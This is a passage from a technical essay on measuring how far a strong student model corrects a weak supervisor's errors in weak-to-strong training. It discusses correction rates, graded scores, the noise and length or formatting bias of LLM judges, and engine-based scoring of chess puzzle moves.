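
where β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Suppose the weak model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, while the untrained student gives them 50% and 30% of the time. Suppose also that the weak model, as evaluator, slightly favours the wrong answer, multiplying its weight by 1.5. With the weak model as the reference, the wrong answer wins by 120 to 5. With the student as the reference, the right answer still wins by 50 to 45, so the student's initial preference survives a mistaken evaluation. The paper reports that Eve outperformed existing methods and was more robust to unreliable feedback. Better overall performance is what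 this argument predicts, but it doesn't separate corrections that the student learned from those it merely kept.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student using the difference between two weak models. It argues that imitating a weak model directly doesn't work well because the weak model's outputs are unlike the student's and imitation limits the student to a lower level of ability. The method instead adds the difference between the logits (the scores that determine each token's probability) of a better and a worse weak model to the student's logits, then trains the student towards the resulting distribution.

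For example, suppose training raises a weak model's probability of the right answer from 5% to 10% and lowers that of its most likely wrong answer from 80% to 70%. The weak model still gets the question wrong, but training has doubled the probability of the right answer and multiplied that of the wrong one by 0.875. If a student starts at 40% for the right answer and 45% for the wrong one, the same changes give relative weights of 80 and about 39, so it switches to the right answer. A student can therefore correct an error by learning from how its weak supervisor improved, even when the supervisor's answer is still wrong.

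*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) also found that a model worse than the student can be useful as a contrast. But it pairs the weak model with a stronger teacher, so any errors the student corrects may be due more to the strong teacher than to the weak model.

### Weak models as critics

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition, and didn't have to solve the problem itself. Working alone, Qwen3-1.7B solved 24 of 60 AIME problems and Qwen3-8B solved 43. With the smaller model's critiques, Qwen3-8B solved 45.

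Comparing those 45 right answers with the critic's own 24 would give at least 21 corrections out of 36 errors. But Qwen3-8B had at least 19 corrections without any critique, so the critiques produced a net gain of only two problems. In another model pair, critiques raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output.

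Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues partly tested this by choosing one critique per question and reusing it for all of the strong model's answers. In one version they chose, where possible, a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With sixteen attempts per question on IFEval, the strong model succeeded on 77.8% of questions without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with these bad ones, so most of the gain remained even when the critique was bad. On GPQA Diamond the bad critiques removed the gain: the strong model scored 83.8% without revision, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with bad ones. The experiments didn't test the strong model revising without a critique, a comparison that would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of revising.

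Jin and colleagues then trained a strong model to answer as it would after reading a helpful critique, but without seeing one. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking correctness requires an answer key, so the training data depended on true labels as well as the weak critic. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. On IFEval it rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. They report accuracy and pass@k, but not how many of the critic's mistakes the strong model overruled. A direct count would record how often the strong model gave the right answer when the critic pointed towards a wrong one.

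## Partial correction on a continuous quality scale

Essays, summaries and chatbot replies are seldom simply right or wrong, so researchers usually score them, for example out of 10. Chess engines score moves in a similar way. Suppose a weak supervisor's summary leaves out three of a report's main points and the student's leaves out one. Both summaries might fail if graded as right or wrong, but a score can show that the student corrected most of the supervisor's omissions.

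### Improvement, deterioration and shortfall

For each item, subtract the supervisor's score from the student's. Then average the gains and the losses separately over all items:

improvement = average of max(student − supervisor, 0)

deterioration = average of max(supervisor − student, 0)

If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, these are the shares of corrections and new errors. As before, subtracting the second from the first gives the net gain, which equals the difference between the two average scores.

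The supervisor's shortfall on an item is the distance from its score to the maximum. The graded version of the correction rate is

share of shortfall removed = average improvement / average shortfall

The table applies this to four outputs scored out of 10.

| Output | Supervisor | Student | Difference | Shortfall | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | +4 | 8 | 50% |
| B | 4 | 6 | +2 | 6 | 33% |
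| C | 7 | 8 | +1 | 3 | 33% |
| D | 9 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 0% |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.0 | +1.5 | 4.5 | 29% |

Improvement is 7 / 4 = 1.75 points, so the student removed 1.75 / 4.5, or 39%, of the shortfall. Deterioration is 0.25 points. Averaging the four percentages in the last column gives 29% instead of 39%.

The average of ratios is much less stable. If the student had scored 10 on output D instead of 8, the ratio of averages would rise from 39% to 44%, but the average of ratios would rise from 29% to 54%, because the supervisor was only one point short of full marks on D. Counting losses makes the average of ratios even less stable, since a fall from 9 to 3 would enter it as −600%. An output on which the supervisor got full marks has no ratio. The ratio of averages avoids these problems by giving more weight to outputs with more room for improvement.

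PGR uses the net gain instead of the improvement, and the strong ceiling's average instead of the maximum score. If the ceiling averaged 8 on these outputs, PGR would be (7 − 5.5) / (8 − 5.5) = 0.6.

### Pass marks

A pass mark turns scores back into right and wrong answers. Output B, which went from 4 to 6, is a correction if the pass mark is 5 but not if it is 7. Across all four outputs, the choice of pass mark can move the correction rate from one extreme to the other:

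| Pass mark | Supervisor's failures | Corrections | New errors | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With whole-number scores, improvement is the sum of the corrections at every possible pass mark. Output A crosses four marks by rising from 2 to 6, B crosses two and C crosses one, which gives the same 7 / 4 = 1.75. A single pass mark makes sense when it has a practical use, such as deciding whether a reply is safe to send. Otherwise, researchers can report the corrections at each mark.

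The meaning of a pass mark also depends on how strict the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed with human graders but failed with one harsh model. Shifting that model's scores to match the human average on 100 essays cut this share to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of the essays, which the human graders had failed.

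### Whether equal score differences mean equal improvements

Averaging score differences assumes that going from 2 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 9. The first change might turn gibberish into a poor answer, and the second might turn a good answer into one fit to publish.

Whether the student does better overall can depend on this assumption. Suppose one output's score rises from 2 to 5 and another's falls from 9 to 7, for an average gain of half a point. If the true value of an output were the square of its score, which would keep the outputs in the same order, the first would gain 21 and the second would lose 32, so the student would have done worse overall.

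*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided extreme scores and bunched their ratings towards the middle. A judge like this would understate an improvement from very bad to very good. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern on the Brazilian essays but warns that errors in the human scores exaggerate it. In a check on four sets of English essays, each with two human raters, the bunching was confirmed in two sets, absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

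*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates an underlying quality for each output separately from the rating it received. This can reveal uneven steps between ratings, but the estimated scale depends on the statistical model.

If only the order of the scores is meaningful, researchers can still count how many outputs got better, got worse or stayed level. In the four-output example, three got better and one got worse. They can also compare pass rates at every possible pass mark. A student that passes at least as many outputs as its supervisor at every mark, and more at some, has the higher average on any scale that preserves the order. The student in the example narrowly misses this standard because only the supervisor has an output that reaches 9. The supervisor would have the higher average only if the step from 8 to 9 were worth more than the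 seven steps the student gained elsewhere combined.

Asking a judge which of two outputs is better also avoids the scale, but the judge may pick a winner when there is hardly any difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared pairs of good answers whose average scores from the same judge differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. The judges still usually chose a winner, and on average 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Such comparisons should therefore allow ties.

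### Improvement that comes from noisy scores

Scores that vary at random create improvement where there is none. Suppose two outputs are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the scores then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average positive part is σ / √(2π), so

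apparent improvement = √2 / √(2π) = 1 / √π ≈ 0.56 points

Apparent deterioration is also 0.56 points, so it cancels the apparent improvement in the net gain. Noise inflates measured improvement most when the student and supervisor are of similar quality. If the student's output is truly one point better, measured improvement averages 1.20 points, and if it is three points better, the average is 3.01.

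Scoring everything twice provides a check. The first pair of scores selects the outputs on which the student seems better, and the second pair measures how much better they are, with all other outputs counted as zero. When the outputs being compared are equally good, the average is zero because the errors in the second pair are independent of the selection. When the student's output is truly one point better, the average is 0.76 because the first pair selects it only 76% of the time. This method tends to understate improvement and the simple method tends to overstate it, so together they give a range for the true value.

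Yagubyan's experiment gives an idea of how large the noise can be. Two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 tasks 50 times each, and repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10. This would produce an apparent improvement of about 0.34 points between equally good answers. One set of answers averaged 9.3, leaving a shortfall of just 0.7, so noise alone could seem to remove about half of it. (This is approximate, because scores so close to the maximum can't vary normally.)

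Other judges score most outputs consistently but occasionally vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored 312 outputs three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the largest gap was 25 points. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), two models scored the same chatbot replies three times. Their self-agreement was 0.27 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual standard for good agreement.

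### Repeated scoring and separate judges

Averaging k independent scores for each output divides the apparent improvement by √k, so four scorings reduce 0.56 points to 0.28. This works only if researchers average the scores before taking the positive part of the difference, because averaging the positive parts from separate scorings leaves the bias unchanged. Even many repeats may not be enough to separate similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, ran its judge ten times on each sampled item, and the remaining uncertainty was about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models in its ranking.

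Repetition also can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three scores per response and reports the judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people for this reason. Sunkavalli's data show how much the difference matters. When a judge scored the same essay again, its score varied with a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000. Judges also had stable disagreements about particular essays, beyond their general strictness, with a standard deviation of about 59 points. If both kinds of error are independent and roughly normal, two equally good essays would show these apparent improvements:

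| Scores for each essay | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|
| One judge, once | 41 points |
| One judge, three times | 36 points |
| One judge, any number of times | at least 33 points |
| Three judges, once each | 24 points |

Three judges scoring once each therefore do better than one judge, no matter how many times that judge scores. This calculation leaves out mistakes that all the judges share, which no panel of similar models would remove.

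Greedy decoding made the scores from Sunkavalli's judges steadier but no closer to human scores, so it isn't a substitute for a panel. It removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores, but moved the judges' average scores by no more than 9 points.

The same judges must score both models' outputs, so that differences in strictness cancel. Even two versions of the same judge can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Scoring the supervisor with the older version and the student with the newer one would have made the student look much worse, even if their essays were identical.

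Changing the judge often affects scores more than rankings. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), two judges not used in training gave different absolute scores from the training judge but nearly always ranked the methods in the same order. *QUEST* (2026) replaced one judge with another on 45 open-ended tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.67. The judges disagreed mainly about responses with similar scores, where a small correction is also hardest to measure.

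### Length and style bias

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for inputs that differ only in surface features. Unlike random noise, this bias can change the net gain. If a judge adds half a point for length and the student always writes more than its supervisor, the student gains half a point on every output without improving any of them.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of responses with the same content. A preference score of +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer version, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

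| Judge | Markdown formatting over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make a response easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o did so 73% to 97% of the time. Because the judges chose between two responses, the results show the direction of the bias but not how many points it would add to a score. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

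Length is sometimes a sign of quality. When the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete response at least 88% of the time. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) therefore measures length bias against known right answers, as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

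In a weak-to-strong study, researchers can remove the formatting from both models' outputs before scoring them, and check whether the student's improvement persists on items where its output is no longer than the supervisor's. Adding judges helps only if their biases differ, and four of the five judges in the table shared a strong preference for formatting.

### Toxicity, safety and legal reasoning

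*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025), first released in 2024, was an early attempt to go beyond classification. It used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, which were already old, and two of its three tasks still had yes-or-no answers. In the safety task, models identified unsafe prompts. Accuracy was 72.5% for the supervisor, 75.0% for the student and 86.3% for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.18. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's accuracy to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors had improved too. In the legal task, models decided whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, and the student again did better than its supervisor.

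Only the toxicity task scored text on a continuous scale. Models continued a prompt, and an automatic tool scored each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The average was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. These averages give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.037 / 0.059, or 0.63. The paper reports 0.373 instead, which is the share of the gap that remained.

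The result looks much smaller when measured against zero toxicity, because the ceiling model was almost as toxic as the student. The net reduction of 0.037 is 14% of the supervisor's 0.259. The averages don't show how much improvement and deterioration make up this reduction. Ye and colleagues also don't report the student's toxicity before training, so the student may already have been less toxic than the supervisor.

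The paper counts text that scores 0.5 or more as toxic. In one example, toxicity fell from 0.505 in the supervisor's text to 0.455 in the student's, which counts as a correction. In another, it fell nearly four times as far, from 0.493 to 0.304, but this doesn't count because the supervisor's text was already below the threshold. Both of the student's continuations were close to nonsense, with phrases such as "a black knight in the face of the world", so a toxicity score can improve without the text getting better in any other respect.

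### Confident weak annotators

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used weak models to choose between pairs of responses. They trained a model of 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a set of human preferences and had it label the rest. A larger student then trained on these labels, with each pair weighted by the weak model's confidence:

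weight = 2 × (probability that the chosen response is better − 0.5)

A pair labelled with 60% confidence gets a weight of 0.2, and one labelled with 95% confidence gets 0.9.

Their main measure is gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scores the student's answer higher than the answer of the supervised finetuned model the student started from. An accuracy of 50% means no overall change. This measures what preference training added to the student, but it doesn't compare the student with its weak supervisor, which chose between responses and wrote none of its own.

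The measure also counts every improvement as one win, whatever its size. In one of the paper's examples, a student's advice on cleaning a baby's teeth scored 7.0, and the starting model's reply that it didn't have the information scored −19.5. In another, two sensible suggestions for using coffee grounds scored 5.6 and 4.0. Some wins may therefore show only that the student had learned to attempt the task.

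Across three datasets, two large students and three training methods, gold reward accuracy averaged 3.3 percentage points higher with confidence-weighted weak labels than with human labels on the same pairs, and 3.4 points higher than with an earlier method that used unweighted weak labels. The second gain can't all be attributed to confidence weighting, because Afzali and colleagues also trained their weak models differently. On one dataset of chatbot replies, their weak models agreed with human preferences about 64% of the time, compared with 52% for the weak models in the earlier method.

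The paper claims that weak labels with 20% of the human annotations beat training on all of them, by 70.3% to 69.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the results are better evidence that the two were similar than that one was superior. The human-label and weak-label students also started from different models, each finetuned on the responses its own labels marked as preferred. If the reward model compared each student with its own starting point, a student could score higher because its starting model was worse.

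GPT-4 served as a second judge and gave some very different absolute results. For one 13-billion-parameter student trained on confidence-weighted labels, gold reward accuracy was 63.5%, but GPT-4 preferred the student's answers only 45.8% of the time. According to the paper, GPT-4 compared the student with the starting model, but the printed prompt compares the student's answer with the dataset's preferred response. If the description is right, the judges disagreed about whether training had helped. If the prompt is right, they were making different comparisons, but GPT-4 compared every student with the same responses, which avoids the problem of unequal starting points. The judges' agreement about which labels worked better is more convincing than either judge's absolute figures. Averaged over the datasets, both put confidence-weighted labels ahead of human labels for both students and all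 three training methods.

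## Chess moves: matching the solution or using engine evaluation

Researchers can check whether a student's chess move matches the solution to a puzzle, or they can use a chess engine to measure how good the move is. Exact match is simpler, but it treats every move other than the solution as equally wrong. Engine evaluation can show that a student replaced a losing move with one almost as good as the solution. The main experiment on weak supervision in chess used exact match.

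### Training on weakly labelled puzzles

Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from it, and the models had to give only the first move. They received the position as a text list of all the moves that led to it. In one easy puzzle, the answer is "Qxc1+", in which Black's queen takes a rook and gives check. If White's bishop recaptures, Black's remaining rook delivers checkmate.

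The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with their true solutions, then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The test used a further 5,000. Each model went through its training puzzles five times. Both the weak labels and the test answers came from greedy decoding, so each label was a single move. In the yes-or-no tasks, the labels also included the supervisor's confidence. A model's score was the share of test puzzles it answered with the correct move.

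With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and accuracy stayed roughly flat as the student grew. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and exceeded 40% for some supervisor-student pairs of similar size. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend in the yes-or-no tasks.

PGR can fall even if students correct just as many errors, because larger models also have higher ceilings. Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and two students each solve 34%. If the smaller student's ceiling is 50% and the larger one's is 70%, their PGRs are 20% and 10%, although both made the same net gain. Burns and colleagues also suspected that accuracy might fall for the largest students.

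The models had some skill at chess before finetuning. Their pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, a good club standard, and the puzzles used the same notation as those games. Zero-shot accuracy therefore improved with model size and was a strong baseline. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below this baseline, so training on the weak labels made them lose more correct moves than they gained.

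Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of weak labels in which the supervisor was most confident. In both the chess and language tasks, this helped when the labels were very inaccurate (around 60% right, for example) but not once they were 70% to 80% right.

### Falling agreement with flat accuracy

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often on the chess puzzles, as they did in the yes-or-no tasks. But in chess, if accuracy stays flat, lower agreement may only mean more changed errors, where the student replaces the supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong move.

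The table shows three invented students tested on 1,000 puzzles, of which their supervisor solved 300. All three solved 320.

| | Smaller student | Larger student, more changed errors | Larger student, more corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 270 | 270 | 195 |
| Corrections | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| New errors | 30 | 30 | 105 |
| Copied errors | 330 | 180 | 255 |
| Changed errors | 320 | 470 | 320 |
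| Agreement | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Correction rate | 7% | 7% | 18% |

Agreement is 15 points lower for both larger students than for the smaller one, but only one of the larger students corrects more errors than the smaller one. For chess, Burns and colleagues report accuracy and overall agreement, and each measure has the same value in the last two columns. Agreement on the puzzles that the supervisor solved would distinguish these columns, since it is 90% in one and 65% in the other. Burns and colleagues published that split for the language tasks but not for chess.

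In chess too, the strong model's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, a sign that the strong model copied more errors than it introduced. The comparison doesn't show how many of the disagreements were corrections.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Weak supervision in chess worked better when the gap between models was small, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each of the three steps.

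Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening out. A simple calculation shows why it can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and the next three model sizes have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each student recovers 40% of the gap between its immediate supervisor and its own ceiling, the three students reach 28%, 41% and 56%. The last student has then recovered about 61% of the gap between the original supervisor and its own ceiling. Training it directly on the original labels with a PGR of 5% would bring it to only 23%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes 40% recovery at every step, even though the accuracy gaps widen as the intermediate models fall short of their ceilings.

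The three steps also used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles in total, while direct training used 50,000. Each model saw only 50,000, but the extra puzzles may have improved the intermediate models' labels. Training a student directly on 150,000 puzzles would show whether the extra puzzles matter.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. This didn't surprise Burns and colleagues, because PGR in those tasks didn't fall as the gap between the models widened.

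When each model in a chain supervises the next, only comparing the final student with the original supervisor measures what the whole chain achieved in correcting errors. Suppose the original supervisor plays a wrong move, the first intermediate model plays a different wrong move, and every later model copies it. The final student has copied its immediate supervisor's error but replaced the original supervisor's error with a different one.

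### How Lichess chooses its puzzles

Exact match is a fair test only if each puzzle has a single right move. Lichess requires this for nearly all its puzzles. Every move in a solution must be an "only move", meaning any other would considerably worsen the player's position. The exception is mate in one, where several moves may give checkmate and any of them should count.

To find suitable positions, Lichess went through 600 million games that already had computer analysis and re-analysed the interesting positions with Stockfish, a leading chess engine, which examined 40 million continuations (nodes) for each one. In *New Puzzles are here!*, which announced the set, the developers said this was 16 times the previous limit and that, after complaints about the old puzzles, they had made sure each new one had one clear solution.

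In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) follow Lichess's method and accept a move as unique if its winning chances exceed those of the second-best move by at least 0.5. The second-best move therefore has to be much worse, by at least 25 percentage points if winning chances run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), as they often do in chess software, or by at least 50 if they run from 0 to 1.

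Burns and colleagues used a 2021 dataset from the Lichess database. If the same rules applied then, exact match was mostly adequate for deciding whether a model had found the best move. Mates in one are the largest known exception. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists about 852,000 of them, roughly one puzzle in seven. This is an upper limit on the share affected, because many of these positions have only one mating move. Longer mating puzzles may also end with a choice of mates, but that doesn't affect a test of the first move.

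Researchers can handle this exception by accepting any move that gives checkmate, which a chess program can verify without an engine. They should also compare moves on the board instead of as text. A strict text comparison would reject "Qxc1" when the solution is "Qxc1+", although the plus sign only indicates check. Lichess's records are also easy to misread, because the first move listed is the opponent's and the solution begins with the second.

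An engine can also be wrong about whether a puzzle has only one good move. *ChessPuzzle.net Version 3*, an announcement from another puzzle site, describes a puzzle that the site withdrew after newer versions of Stockfish found two more moves that gave White a big advantage. A student that played either of those moves would have failed an exact match with the old solution.

Exact match is much less suitable for positions from ordinary games, because several moves are often about equally good and exact match counts only one of them as correct.

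### Scoring a move with an engine

Engines usually express evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of +300 means an advantage equivalent to three pawns. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, the score combines the pieces on the board with features such as king safety and pawn structure.

The same difference in centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lichess gives the example of losing 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position but almost irrelevant when the game is already won or lost. It therefore converts centipawns into a winning chance. The formula, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, simplifies to

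winning chance = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A score of 0 gives 50%, +300 gives 75%, +600 gives 90% and +1,000 gives 97.5%. Falling from 0 to −300 lowers a player's percentage by 25 points, while falling from +1,000 to +700 lowers it by less than 5.

An engine-based measure of correction then takes four steps:

1. Find the best move and evaluate the position after it.
2. Evaluate the positions after the supervisor's move and after the student's move.
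3. Convert all three scores to winning chances for the player who moved.
4. Subtract each model's winning chance from the best move's to get its loss, and calculate how much of the supervisor's loss the student removed.

The third step is easy to get wrong because the opponent is next to move. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that some tools report scores from the point of view of the side to move and others from White's. A researcher who forgot to reverse the sign would record a 70% chance as 30%.

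Suppose the best move gives a 75% chance of winning, the supervisor's move 20% and the student's move 70%. Under exact match, this is a changed error and not a correction, because the two models chose different moves and both missed the best one. Under engine evaluation, the supervisor loses 55 percentage points and the student loses 5, so the student removed 50 / 55, or 91%, of the supervisor's loss.

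The share of loss removed over many positions is the total improvement divided by the supervisor's total loss, as with scores for text. The table adds three positions to the example.

| Position | Best move | Supervisor | Student | Exact match | Student's change in winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 70% | changed error | +50 points |
| B | 75% | 20% | 15% | changed error | −5 points |
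| C | 60% | 60% | 58% | new error | −2 points |
| D | 90% | 40% | 90% | correction | +50 points |

Each model found the best move once, so exact match counts one correction and one new error, for a net gain of zero. By the engine's evaluation, the student removed 100 of the supervisor's 160 points of loss, or 62.5%, and added 7 points elsewhere. Exact match also gives A and B the same label, although the student's move was nearly perfect in A and worse than its supervisor's in B.

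Position A would fail the uniqueness test that Feng and colleagues describe for Lichess puzzles, because it has a move only 5 points worse than the best. If the required gap is 25 points and the best move gives a 90% chance, no other move can give more than 65%. A student that replaced a 10% move with a 60% one would still remove 50 of the 80 points of loss. Engine evaluation can therefore reveal sizeable partial corrections on puzzles like those of Burns and colleagues, but the near-complete corrections that exact match misses will mostly occur in ordinary positions.

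### Sound moves and the choice of scale

Some researchers may want to count sound moves instead of averaging losses. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of language models' chess play, uses Lichess's thresholds, which class a drop of 10 points in winning chance as an inaccuracy, 20 points as a mistake and 30 points as a blunder. In position A, the supervisor blundered and the student's move wasn't an inaccuracy, so the student's move would count as a correction.

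*Zugwise* (2026), a study of software that reads handwritten records of chess games, uses centipawns instead and calls a move sound if it loses fewer than 50. In centipawns, the best move in A is worth about +298 and the student's about +230. The student's move loses about 68, so it is unsound by this standard and no longer counts as a correction. Researchers should choose the threshold and its scale before they see the results.

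The result also depends on how engine evaluations are converted to winning chances. The forum thread contrasts Lichess's curve with Stockfish's guidance that a one-pawn advantage means about a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, that is an expected score of about 75%, while Lichess's formula gives 59%. A steeper curve of the same shape, set to give 75% at one pawn, would raise the share of loss removed in A from 91% to 96%. The supervisor and student would still rank in the same order in any one position, but averages over many positions could change more.

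### Forced mates and saturated scores

When an engine finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. *LLM CHESS* replaces every winning mate with +1,000 and every losing one with −1,000. Since it leaves other scores unchanged, a position evaluated at +1,500 without a forced mate would rank above a certain win. Capping all scores at 1,000 would prevent this, as would giving any forced win a winning chance of 100% and any forced loss 0%.

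Under either rule, a student that finds mate in five instead of mate in two still gets full credit. That seems right if the aim is to win the game. Exact match would reject the slower mate, as did ChessPuzzle.net's earlier software, which sometimes told solvers there was a better move. If the task is to find the shortest mate, exact match is the better measure.

Very large advantages create a similar problem because the winning chance can hardly rise. A move that raises the score from +600 to +1,200 adds six pawns but only about 9 points of winning chance. Such scores are common in Lichess puzzles, of which 2.44 million lead to an advantage of at least six pawns and 1.97 million end in checkmate, together about 70% of the set. The uniqueness rule reduces this problem, since any wrong move must lower the winning chance a good deal. Ordinary positions have no such rule, so nearly all moves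 will look equally good in a game that is already won.

Some studies leave these positions out. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) excludes forced mates and overwhelming advantages, and keeps only positions where the best move is worth between +75 and +125 centipawns, or a winning chance of about 57% to 61%. *ChessQA* (2025) skips stored evaluations that indicate mate. Either filter would simplify a study of weak supervision but would also discard many tactical positions where a supervisor is likely to make a serious mistake.

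### Search depth

An engine's evaluation can change with search depth (roughly, how many moves ahead it searches). The Lichess database gives a sample position with three stored analyses at different depths. White is to move, and the scores are in centipawns from White's point of view.

| Depth | Pawn to h6 | Bishop to e4 | Bishop to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | +190 | +186 | +176 |
| 34 | not listed | +292 | +277 |
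| 36 | not listed | +311 | not listed |

At depth 31, the engine rates the pawn move best by 4 centipawns, so requiring an exact match would reject the bishop move to e4. In both deeper searches, the engine rates that bishop move best.

Mixing search depths can also make the student seem to improve on the supervisor when there is almost no improvement. Suppose the supervisor moves the bishop to g3 and the student moves it to e4. At the same depth, the student's winning chance is about 1 point higher. If the researcher took the supervisor's score from depth 31 and the student's from depth 36, the difference would be 10 points. Lichess's stored evaluations come from users' browsers running various versions of Stockfish, so researchers would do better to run one version themselves, with the same search limit for every move.

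Separate searches can rate a model's move above the supposed best move, which produces a negative loss. *Zugwise* sets these losses to zero. This keeps impossible values out of the average, but it also turns random differences between searches into small apparent losses. Re-evaluating the best move with a deeper search is better when there is time.

Shallow searches are riskiest when the right move looks bad at first, such as a sacrifice that gains an advantage only several moves later. An engine with too small a search limit might score a student's correct sacrifice as a blunder. Feng and colleagues used the difference between shallow and deep evaluations to identify counter-intuitive puzzles. About 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles met their criterion, but the share may be higher among the positions that a weak supervisor gets wrong.

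### Outplaying the training data

In separate work, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language-model-style network on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most likely moves more strongly, can produce this effect.

If 40% of players find the best move in a position, 30% make one mistake and 30% make another, a model that reproduces these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the model plays the best move about 90% of the time. Most players missed the best move, but it was still the most common choice because their mistakes were split between two moves.

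This works less well when the labels come from one supervisor that always gives its most likely move. If the supervisor regularly makes the same mistake in similar positions, no other players' moves can outvote that mistake. Better overall play also doesn't show which of the supervisor's moves the student corrected. *Transcendence* is therefore evidence that models can surpass their training data in chess, but it doesn't give a correction rate.

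No weak-to-strong study seems to have measured corrections in chess with an engine, although *LLM CHESS* and others already evaluate language models' moves this way. Repeating the experiment of Burns and colleagues with engine scores would take fairly little computation. Their 5,000 test puzzles would need at most 15,000 evaluations, one each for the best move, the supervisor's move and the student's move. At 40 million nodes per evaluation and a million nodes per second, this would take one processor core about a week. The researchers would also have to decide how to score illegal moves, which a language model can write but an engine can't evaluate. Counting them as lost games and reporting their number separately would prevent a student that only learned to write legal moves from appearing to have corrected its supervisor's chess.

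## Preference flips: when the student overrules a weak ranking

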